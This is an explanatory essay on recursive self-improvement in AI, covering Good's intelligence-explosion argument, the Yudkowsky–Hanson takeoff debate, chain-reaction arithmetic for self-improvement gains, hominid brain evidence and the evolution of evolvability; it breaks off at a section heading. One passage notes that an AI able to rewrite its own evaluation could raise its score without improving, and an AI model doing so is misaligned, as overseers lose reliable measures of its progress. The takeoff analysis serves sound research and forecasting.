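# Recursive self-improvement and its precedents in evolution and technology

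## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as a precedent?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improving a system also makes it better at improving itself or its successors. The term is used mostly in artificial intelligence. Designing an AI system takes intellectual work, and if AI can do that work, a better AI may be able to design an even better one. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in AI capability caused by this process.

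The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann puzzled over why machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things give rise to more complex ones. He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, but that above it they can build more capable ones, in a process that "can become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). In 1951 Alan Turing described ways in which computers might learn and improve, and expected them to outstrip people before long (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, tied the explosion to machines designing machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine is good enough, people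 can have it design an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur.

### Good's argument

Good's best-known version dates from 1965, in a paper titled "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". It is one paragraph long. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes most of it before trying to turn it into something one could calculate with. Spelled out, the steps are:

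1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can. If humans designed it, that includes machines better than itself.
4. The better machine is a better designer too, so the step repeats.
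5. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good implied the fourth step but did not state it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes it as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

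The first three steps are close to true by definition, but Good compares the machine with any single person. Thousands of people design computers together, and a machine that outperforms each of them does not necessarily outperform all of them combined. Yudkowsky has an imagined sceptic raise a version of this objection, saying that no one agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science.

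The larger gap lies between steps four and five. Suppose the second machine is 10 points better than the first, the third is 5 points better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, yet none ever gets more than 20 points above the first. To rule this out, Good needs a further premise about the size of the steps. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his paragraph does not establish whether this thesis holds, or over what range.

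### Narrow and broad senses

The term has a narrow sense and a broad one, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense, as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms". For example, an AI given the task of finding a better way to store and retrieve its memories might find one and install it in itself. It would then remember better, which would make it slightly better at the next such task. No person takes part, and nobody has to train a new system or build a new chip.

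By 2013, Yudkowsky was using the broad sense, which also counts an AI that writes its successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers. He argued that a definition of self-improvement is at fault if it excludes a program that works on its own code for a week and emerges with world-changing technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even more broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all the work of building the next AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off.

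Most public discussion in 2026 concerns AI that helps to build its successors while people remain involved. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, describes the stages in *When AI builds itself*, from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. It reserves the phrase "full recursive self-improvement" for something beyond these stages. Scientific American reports that Anthropic means the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. AI had not reached that point in mid-2026, because people still chose the research goals, judged the results and decided which systems went forward, according to Jungco in *Anthropic Warning*. At about the same time, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which also reports observers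 stressing how far coding agents are from full recursive self-improvement. The two companies' statements conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing an end point and OpenAI a process that can be partly under way.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. In the narrow sense of recursive self-improvement, it is simply one program that is both the improver and the thing improved. In the broad sense, a line of AI models gets better, and those models produce the improvement together with a company's staff, computers and data. The models' share of the work then has to be measured.

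Both senses require more than improvement at a task. A chess program that trains by playing against itself gets better at chess, but its training method doesn't change, and it gets no better at making chess programs. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) requires that a system turn its gains into a stronger capacity for later gains, which repeated optimization alone does not do. Wen finds that some systems have improved the way they produce their updates, in limited settings, but that none has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues use a finer scale, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is plain self-modification, as in a computer virus that changes its code to avoid detection. Next is "weak" recursive self-improvement, which means getting better within a fixed method, and then "strong", which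 means improving the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. They are judging individual systems, not how much a whole laboratory speeds up when its researchers work with AI.

Three terms help apply this distinction outside AI. The object level consists of the things that get better, such as organisms, bridges and programs. The meta level is the process that improves them, such as natural selection, human thought or AI research. A protected level is any part of that process that its own products never change, and the usual example is the human brain. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Recursive Self-Improvement* denies that human progress has been recursive at all, because people pass on knowledge and tools but still think with the same brains they had fifty thousand years ago. Yudkowsky starts from the same observation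 when he argues that AI breaks with all precedent.

### Takeoff and the two usual comparisons

Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. The dispute took its familiar shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers a later round, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the gradual view and made it testable. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even this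 "slow" takeoff would involve growth about six times faster than today's. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In a gradual takeoff, people would see the change coming and have time to study weaker systems before stronger ones arrived and to involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, safety methods would have to be ready before anyone could test them on the systems that matter, and whoever owned the first such system might control what happened next.

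Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so forecasters rely on a reference class, which is a set of past cases they treat as similar enough to the new case to predict from. For example, an insurer might price a new driver's policy by looking at other drivers of the same age. Two reference classes come up often in forecasts about AI.

Those who favour ordinary technology as the precedent expect many small advances by many people. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment when industrialization happened. Christiano gives a general reason to expect gradual progress. If someone can build an impressive thing this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful version last year. Chess programs, ships and the British economy all improved along fairly smooth curves.

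Those who favour evolution as a precedent point to the short step from ape to human brains. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a cleverer animal, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The second increase took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, would put about one year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI. The essay presents this comparison as forced, and it is, since nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds.

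Christiano's reply gives a better reason for caution. He argues that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build tools, so large gains in those abilities could go unused until circumstances changed. AI companies constantly select for usefulness and would pick up such gains as they appeared. Yudkowsky partly agrees, and expects the curve to look at least somewhat different when people aim directly at general ability. *Hard Takeoff* had already given another reason, calling the evolutionary evidence a light suggestion because several million years is enough time for many separate changes as well as for one decisive change.

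The technology class also includes both gradual and abrupt changes. Yudkowsky's examples of abrupt change include the first aeroplane and the atomic bomb. With enough cases to choose from, a forecaster can get whatever answer he likes, and an old name for arguing by picking rival reference classes is "reference class tennis".

A precedent for recursive self-improvement must contain a loop in which the products of a process feed back into it and change how well it works. Some cases are cited because something appeared suddenly, but that doesn't show that it helped make its successor. The atomic bomb, for example, appeared suddenly but did not design later bombs. Many past cases contain some loop of this kind, so the useful question is how strong the loop was.

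### Closure, gain and generation time

Three questions can be put to any such case, and to AI as well.

Closure is the share of the work of improvement done by the thing being improved. A hammer that a smith uses to forge a better hammer has very little closure, because the smith supplies the design, effort and judgement. For AI, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes both ends of the scale. At one end, AI helps with tasks such as writing code, analysing papers and generating training data. At the other, it handles the entire cycle, from formulating the research questions to testing the finished system. Partial closure limits how much AI can speed up research. If a round of research takes ten weeks and AI does nine weeks' worth of it instantly, the round still takes one week, however capable the AI becomes, until it can do the remaining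 part too.

The gain, written *k*, is the number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. Yudkowsky explains it with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago on December 2, 1942. He uses it as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Here the gain is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

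The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads on average to 0.5 more, those lead to 0.25, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2. In general, if the total is *S*, everything after the first term is *k* times the whole series, so *S* = 1 + *kS*, and *S* = 1/(1−*k*). The formula holds only when the gain *k* is below 1, because at 1 or above the sum grows without limit.

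| Gain (*k*) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |
| 2 | 2,047 | about 2.3 quadrillion | no limit |

In the row for a gain of 0.9, the loop multiplies every outside improvement by ten, but it still dies out when the outside improvements stop. So evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not by itself show that the gain is above 1. Gains of 0.9 and 1.1 are also not easy to tell apart after ten rounds.

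The gain can also change over time. Yudkowsky sets out the argument for an "intelligence fizzle", in which easy discoveries run out and each further step requires exponentially more computing power, so that *k* falls below 1. *Hard Takeoff* describes the opposite case, in which an AI gets hold of far more computers and can apply each new improvement on a larger scale. This raises *k* without any new idea, much as adding uranium to a pile gives each neutron more atoms to hit.

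The generation time of a self-improvement loop is the time from one improvement to the next improvement it makes possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls it a neglected parameter in models of AI growth, and Fermi's pile shows how much it can matter. The pile had a gain of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut it down. That is about 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold rise. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same gain, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken less than a second and a half.

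Without the late neutrons, the gain in Fermi's pile was only 0.9946, so the fast loop would have died out on its own. The slow loop kept the reaction going and set its pace. AI also has fast and slow loops. An agent can revise its own instructions in minutes, but a new model takes months to train and a new chip factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky's explosive scenario requires an AI that is "prompt critical", with enough gain in its fast loops that it does not have to wait for new factories. If the fast loops have less gain than that, AI could still improve itself without limit, but only as fast as people build factories.

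## Why might neither evolution nor technology be a guide?

Evolution and technology suggest different speeds for AI, but Yudkowsky thinks neither shows how fast an AI could progress by redesigning itself. In both, whatever does the improving stays nearly the same while its products get better. Natural selection worked on apes much as it had worked on fish, and the people who designed jet engines had the same kind of brain as the people who first planted wheat. An AI that redesigned itself would also change what does the improving.

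Yudkowsky made this case in a series of blog essays in 2008. Hanson (2008), who argued the other side, tried to summarize it in *AI Go Foom*. In his summary, people change themselves mainly by thinking new thoughts, while a machine could rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware. Its intelligence should therefore grow faster, and a faster grower eventually wins from any starting point. Yudkowsky replied that his thesis was about the shape of the curves. He argued that if you fit any reasonable curves to past progress and then let the output feed back into the improver, progress will be either flat or explosive.

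### The protected level

Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay *Optimization and the Singularity* starts with what he calls an optimization process, which is anything that reliably finds rare good designs among a huge number of bad ones. Shuffling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce anything that drives. Engineers find the rare working arrangement by thinking, and natural selection finds equally rare ones, such as a cat, by keeping whatever reproduces best.

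A cat is far more complicated than the evolutionary process that produced it, which Yudkowsky sums up as "mutate, recombine, reproduce". Each adaptation makes others possible, but a better cat doesn't change the process by which later cats evolve. That process is like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs and stays the same however elaborate they become.

For most of history, brains did not alter this arrangement. What a cat learns dies with the cat, and a beaver can't work out how to build a beehive. Humans escaped both limits because they can design almost anything and pass on skills through language and writing. A programmer can also design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. But the brain then became a protected level too. People can learn from science how to think,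 yet the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

Yudkowsky grants some exceptions. Cells, DNA and sex changed how natural selection itself works, and writing and science changed how people think. He considers these changes few and simple, the sort of idea a good programmer has in the first ten minutes of planning a system. Yet biologists use the changes to natural selection to divide the history of life into epochs. He thinks this is because evolution began as an accident and worked so badly that a few small improvements to the process could start a new epoch. The exceptions partly support his case, because if slight changes to the improver did so much, thorough ones might do far more. But they also show that self-improving loops have occurred before, and evolution may have improved its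 own ability to evolve in many more ways than he lists.

A self-redesigning AI would still have some fixed parts. The machine code its processor runs would stay the same at first, and the laws of physics would never change. Yudkowsky claims that no fixed part would do the optimizing, whereas the human brain is a fixed part that does a great deal of it. He did not expect every new invention to break old trends. If drugs that each added five IQ points came into use, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years, because the basic structure would still be in place.

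He also warned that the argument was "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions, and added that he was using other beliefs, which he had not yet published, to decide which analogies to make. By his own account, the analogy alone is not enough to support the conclusion.

### Five levels of improvement

In December 2008 Yudkowsky divided the work of improvement into five levels. He calls the boundaries "semi-arbitrary", but they show where he thinks the self-improvement loop is missing.

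| Level | What it covers | In human history | In a self-redesigning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection | Programmers at first, later the AI itself |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic machinery | Neural circuitry, roughly constant for ten thousand years | The AI's own algorithms |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Science, mathematics | The same, in a form the AI can use |
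| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works | The same |
| Object | Particular problems | Building a bridge | Any task, including redesigning the AI |

Natural selection built a brain, people with such brains developed science, science produced a theory of gravity, and an engineer used the theory to design a bridge. Bridges in turn help science, because a country with good bridges grows richer and can pay for more scientists, who add to knowledge and metaknowledge, but no bridge has ever changed the engineer's neurons.

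An AI that writes a chess program is in the same position as the engineer. But if the AI designs a better memory system and installs it in itself, its solution to an object-level problem (the bottom row of the table) becomes part of the machinery that solves problems (the top row).

How much this matters depends on how much the cognitive level contributes. Yudkowsky argues that people badly underrate it because they can't observe it in themselves. Healthy adults all have roughly the same circuitry, so differences in what they achieve seem to come from knowledge and method. One has to look at another species, such as the chimpanzee, to see the circuitry vary, and a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being told to test its ideas by experiment. He draws the same lesson from early AI programs, which showed no real intelligence even after researchers filled them with facts by hand. On this view,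 all the gains from schools, laboratories and libraries came while the largest contributor, the circuitry, did not change.

### Feeding the output back

The mathematics behind the argument is short. Let *y* be the total improvement so far, *t* the time and *m* a constant rate. An improver that never changes and faces steady difficulty produces

*y* = *mt*,

which is a straight line. If the improvements feed back into the improver, the speed of progress depends on how much progress there has already been:

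d*y*/d*t* = *my*.

Dividing both sides by *y* and integrating gives *y* = *y*₀e^(*mt*), where *y*₀ is the starting level. That is exponential growth.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. After 50 years, an owner who spends the interest will have received $500, while one who uses it to buy more bonds on the same terms will have gained about $11,600. Both owners earn the same rate of return and differ only in how they use the interest.

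He did not think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI. Actual progress involves all five levels, each building on the ones above it, and closing the loop would connect them all. The equations show only why a trend from before the loop closed might be a poor guide to what comes after.

In 2013, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to computer chips. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while human engineers do the work. Now let the engineers be programs that run on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The total is

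18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 36 months,

by which time the speed would be infinite. Physical limits rule that out, and Yudkowsky does not offer it as a forecast. He also expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware. The part he keeps is that chips should improve faster than they did when the engineers' speed was fixed.

Yudkowsky once put this point to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart of computing power continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as their designers' ability. That is possible, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. At a million times human speed, a designer would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if the next generation of chips still took 18 months.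 He grants, however, that slow experiments and factories might hold such designers back.

### The evidence from hominid brains

None of this produces an intelligence explosion if intelligence soon becomes too hard to improve, as in the "intelligence fizzle". Yudkowsky's main evidence against such a limit comes from hominids, the line that leads to modern humans.

Natural selection improved hominid brains through small changes to existing designs, without insight. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It also did not take exponentially more hardware, since by his 2008 figures the human brain is only about three times as large as expected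 for a primate of human size.

There is an obvious way for this to mislead. Once hominids were competing mainly by outwitting one another, selection on brains may have become far more intense, and a stronger push could have hidden a steeper slope. Yudkowsky takes this seriously and answers it with population genetics. Suppose a mutation raises its bearers' average reproductive success by a fraction *s*, in a population of *N*. Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 100,000:

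| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 7,700 |

At 25 years per generation, the second row comes to more than 190,000 years for a single mutation that will probably be lost anyway. Brains changed too quickly for the change to have come from a long series of smaller and smaller gains.

But the formula measures reproduction, not intelligence. If hominids strongly preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Improvements in thinking might then have become steadily smaller while evolution kept up its pace. Yudkowsky grants that this weakens the evidence somewhat, but thinks only a strained reading of the record would show diminishing returns.

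The growth of the human brain is separate evidence that additional thought was still worth the energy it used. He attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better circuitry rather than more of it, so the fourfold difference in brain volume reveals little about the value of size alone. But the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, more efficient circuitry would have let the brain shrink and do the same work with less energy. It grew instead, much as people may spend more on lighting when lighting becomes cheaper.

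Another worry is luck, because intelligence may be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, and nobody would be around to notice on the planets where it failed to. Yudkowsky draws on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which finds that if intelligence depends on several very improbable steps, those steps tend to fall at roughly equal intervals on the rare planets that complete them all. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to be one of those intervals, so luck probably does not explain that last stretch, though it might explain the origin of life or of multicellular animals.

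The hardest inference is from evolution to engineering. Yudkowsky argues that a designer with foresight should more easily find anything that blind selection can find. Evolution has almost never produced a freely turning wheel because useful intermediate stages are so rare, while an engineer can picture the finished wheel. But even if engineering is easier overall, its progress may not follow the same curve as evolution's. Engineers might need 80 years to build something as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, even though evolution covered the second distance much faster than the first. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but says it would astonish him, mainly because no observation suggests such a pattern.

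The hominid record is therefore decent evidence that there is no barrier to improvement somewhere below human intelligence, but it provides no evidence about what lies above that level. Because an outside process improved hominid brains, the record also can't be used to estimate the gain for minds that improve themselves.

### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky argued that steady selection had improved brains at a constant or slightly rising pace, and that roughly constant brains had then produced knowledge and technology exponentially or faster. If that knowledge were used to improve the brains producing it, he concluded, progress "should either flatline or blow up". Some programs that improve themselves had already flatlined. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can optimize itself once and gain some speed, but a second pass adds nothing. EURISKO, a program that rewrote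 some of its own problem-solving rules, improved for a while and then ran out of improvements. An outcome in between, with AI speeding up at a pace people could comfortably follow, would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a requirement he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that the constant *m* in the equation d*y*/d*t* = *my* can have any value. The doubling time is ln 2/*m*, so the system doubles about every 35 years if *m* is 0.02 a year, every year if it is 0.7, and every day if it is 250. Growth can also occur at any rate in between. The equation shows that feedback changes the shape of a curve, but a dichotomy between slow and fast growth needs something more, such as returns that rise with each round. Growth models can test whether returns rise this way.

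Yudkowsky put the claim more modestly in the same discussion. He said that most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, and the comfortable range seems normal only because people live in it. Likewise, most possible rates of self-improvement are much slower or much faster than a human timescale. Another commenter replied that AI does not get its rate by chance, because people do the early work and keep building its parts for some time afterwards. This is a strong reply, because a loop is tied to the human timescale as long as it needs people for some of its steps.

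In the later, slightly softer version, Yudkowsky speaks of "bottleneck or breakthrough" and allows a border region in which a mind improves itself slowly and steadily, though he expects any such mind to be drifting towards the explosive side. He also describes a middle position, which he calls "intelligence combustion" and attributes roughly to Hanson. In this position, the gain is slightly above 1, as he takes it to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate as it takes over more of the work.

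He had already named two loopholes in 2008. The curves might change abruptly just beyond the part anyone has observed, or intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not. He called both small, but the second looks larger, partly because of his own later remarks. In 2013 he suspected that in many fields exponentially growing investment in science was producing a roughly constant amount of progress each year, which is the pattern the second loophole describes. He blamed the way large research communities work rather than the difficulty of the problems, and an AI might avoid that problem.

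Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his claim ruled out, which is unusual for a claim of this kind. If he was right, a self-modifying AI should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very clever human and then stop. Programmers also should not be able to push an AI smoothly up to that level and somewhat beyond without an explosion following. He allowed that they might bring one smoothly as far as an average human, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

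Progress so far looks more like that unlikely case than like a sudden jump. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. Algorithms also became about three times as efficient each year, mostly through many small changes. People have therefore improved AI a great deal without a loop of self-improvement taking over. This does not refute the stall-or-explode claim, which is about AI that does the redesigning itself.

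### Does the past already contain such loops?

Hanson called Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism" and tried to test it against history. If changes to the process that makes improvements matter most, natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest jumps in growth. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought the next largest, and everything else much smaller ones.

He found little support for that ranking. According to the source he used, the main events in the fossil record are the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), filament-forming bacteria (3.5 billion), single-celled organisms with complex cells (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction in such organisms (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of these five changed the improver. More recently, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, though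 on Yudkowsky's account the arrival of humans should have had a much larger effect than the other two.

The causes don't fit well either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve harvests. Hanson thought it more likely that farming began because people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier societies without much effect, so he guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which required a large and dense economy.

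Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. He wanted to know how quickly better designs appear, which populations and harvests do not directly measure. For example, if a wolf burns 10% more energy but hunts 20% better, its descendants may replace all other wolves and still leave fewer wolves than before, because the supply of rabbits is limited. Farming mattered because it fed a hundred times as many people and left a surplus to support specialists, and in that sense an object-level trick affected the meta level.

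This answer is a large concession. If sowing seeds can strengthen the improver, the levels are not fully separate, and ordinary technology already contains some of the feedback that was supposed to be new. The answer also leaves the theory hard to check. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change at the meta level to cause the next speedup if past speedups had no clear connection with such changes.

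By December, the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky had come down to which abstractions to use. Hanson wrote that one can describe a new thing as entirely new or as another example of something familiar, depending on which abstractions one emphasizes. He said that one kind of growth had opened up new channels for growth before, and that an AI clever enough to alter its own architecture might be another case. Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to represent the feedback loop of self-improvement can't show that the loop makes no difference. He compared relying on one to predicting how a bird would fly above the atmosphere from how it flies within it.

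Hanson's rule was to test new abstractions on nearby cases, where data are plentiful, before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone following that rule could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper adds a case from economics. Economists had observed that inflation and unemployment tended to move in opposite directions while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that a trend can be trusted only while the behaviour behind it stays the same. Past progress in computing depended on the work of human engineers, so replacing them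 could break the trend.

Lucas's point is a good reason to distrust an old growth rate, but we can't derive a new one from it. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on whether past trends must continue, and Hanson on whether history shows how large the break would be. Hanson also objected, without relying on history, that the ability to change one's own design does not bring the wisdom to improve it.

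### Is any loop free of protected levels?

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a program that understands and edits its own code. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* doubted that AI would work that way. The commenter expected the code to be short and already well optimized, and the mind itself to be a vast collection of learned numbers, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own neurons. Others in the discussion replied that this hardly matters, because an AI that can write a better AI doesn't need to edit itself.

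The doubter's description fits modern AI fairly well. Genewein and colleagues explain that developers train a large network to predict text and other human-produced data, adjust it through further stages of training, and then freeze its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A finished model can help build its successor, but several things normally carry over, including the training method, the chips and much of the data.

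Yudkowsky's test for these leftovers is whether they do any of the optimizing. Chips mostly don't, because they carry out instructions like his machine code, although they limit how many a developer can run. Data are a harder case, because they contain the results of centuries of human thought and shape what a model learns. The training method clearly does some of the optimizing. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the network makes fewer errors, which is the job natural selection did for brains. When an AI speeds up the writing of a laboratory's software, its successor still gets its abilities from the same training method.

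The training method can change, however. An AI might propose a better one, and its developers could use it to train the next model. By contrast, people have not redesigned the human brain in ten thousand years of discoveries. The training method is better seen as slow to change than as protected, because it can change only about once per generation of models. It is then useful to ask how often each part of the process changes and how much of the change comes from AI.

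Genewein and colleagues divide AI self-improvement by what changes, using names from human evolution. "Genetic" self-improvement alters the code and hardware designs from which developers build AI systems. "Memetic" self-improvement, the counterpart of culture, works through reusable products such as papers, proofs and training data. "Cooperative" self-improvement comes from specialization, when the resources it saves go into further specialization. Human genes changed slowly, so most recent human improvement came from culture and cooperation. AI systems can access their own blueprints quickly and in detail, so genetic self-improvement could matter much more for them.

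Recursive self-improvement resembles genetic evolution in what gets changed, so Hanson could cite evolution as a familiar abstraction that fits, and the comparison seems to make self-improvement less new. But it leaves out what makes the change. Genes do not study the genome and propose a better one, while an AI working on its own design would be doing something close to that.

Under the same scheme, protecting a level from change doesn't necessarily prevent a loop from making very large gains, at least where the rules of a game determine who has won. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each version produced games, and training on those games produced a stronger version. AlphaZero reached superhuman play even though its "genetic" setup stayed fixed throughout.

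Most research has no such referee. An AI that could rewrite everything else would still need a way to tell whether a change had made it better, and Genewein and colleagues consider this need one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. A test that people keep fixed is itself a protected level, and it determines what the AI optimizes for. But if the AI can rewrite the test too, it can raise its score without getting any better.

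## Has evolution improved its own ability to evolve?

Evolution produced the enzymes that copy and repair DNA, and a mutation in the gene for one of them can change how often every other gene mutates. In every living cell, then, a product of evolution can alter the process of evolution. Yudkowsky, by contrast, holds that natural selection stayed nearly the same while its products improved, with a few exceptions such as DNA and sex.

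Evolvability is a population's capacity to generate heritable variation that selection can use. According to *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation* (Ogbunugafor, 2023), the idea entered the scientific literature in the 1990s and has had several competing definitions since. Some biologists count only variation that helps an organism, while others count any heritable variation.

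There are two main routes to higher evolvability. Suppose a population has *N* members, each offspring gets *U* new mutations on average, and a share *p* of those mutations is useful. The supply of useful mutations per generation is then

*N* × *U* × *p*.

In a population of a million, with one mutation per thousand offspring and one useful mutation in ten thousand, the supply is 0.1 useful mutations per generation, or one every ten generations. Raising the mutation rate *U* tenfold brings that to one per generation, but also brings ten times as many harmful mutations. Raising *p*, the share of mutations that are useful, tenfold gives the same increase without the extra harmful ones. That share depends on the genome's mutational neighbourhood, the variants within a mutation or two of it.

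### Why selection for adaptability is a puzzle

A mutation spreads if its carriers reproduce better now, regardless of what it may make possible a thousand generations later. A higher mutation rate even reduces reproductive success in the short term, because far more mutations are harmful than helpful. So it is not obvious how selection could favour an ability to adapt later.

One solution is second-order selection. A gene that raises the mutation rate sits in the same genome as the mutations it causes. If one of those mutations is very beneficial, its carriers take over the population and the rate-raising gene spreads with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. This requires no foresight, because the benefit has already appeared when the gene spreads. Wagner (2023), in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, notes that this works only under restrictive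 conditions, such as very large populations or high mutation rates.

Wagner looked for mutations that avoid the problem by bringing an immediate benefit as well. He used published growth measurements for 7,882 variants of a bacterial protein and compared each variant with its neighbours, the variants one mutation away. A beneficial mutation counted as evolvability-enhancing if it raised the average fitness of the neighbours by more than its own benefit:

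(average fitness of the mutant's neighbours) − (average fitness of the original's neighbours) > (fitness of the mutant) − (fitness of the original).

Without the right-hand side of the condition, almost any beneficial mutation would qualify, because later mutations build on it. Only 681 of 175,552 mutations (0.39%) met the condition. After one of them, the share of next mutations that were beneficial rose from 20.6% to 36.3%. But the effect mattered only briefly. In simulated evolution on the same data, the typical run had passed 90% of the maximum fitness by its fourth step, which left little to speed up. This is partly because the variants differed at only three positions in the protein, so runs needed few steps.

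Selection can also act on whole lineages. If the environment keeps changing, lineages that fail to adapt die out and more adaptable ones replace them. Many biologists have doubted that this matters much, because selection among individuals is usually far stronger.

### Bacteria that mutate a hundred times faster

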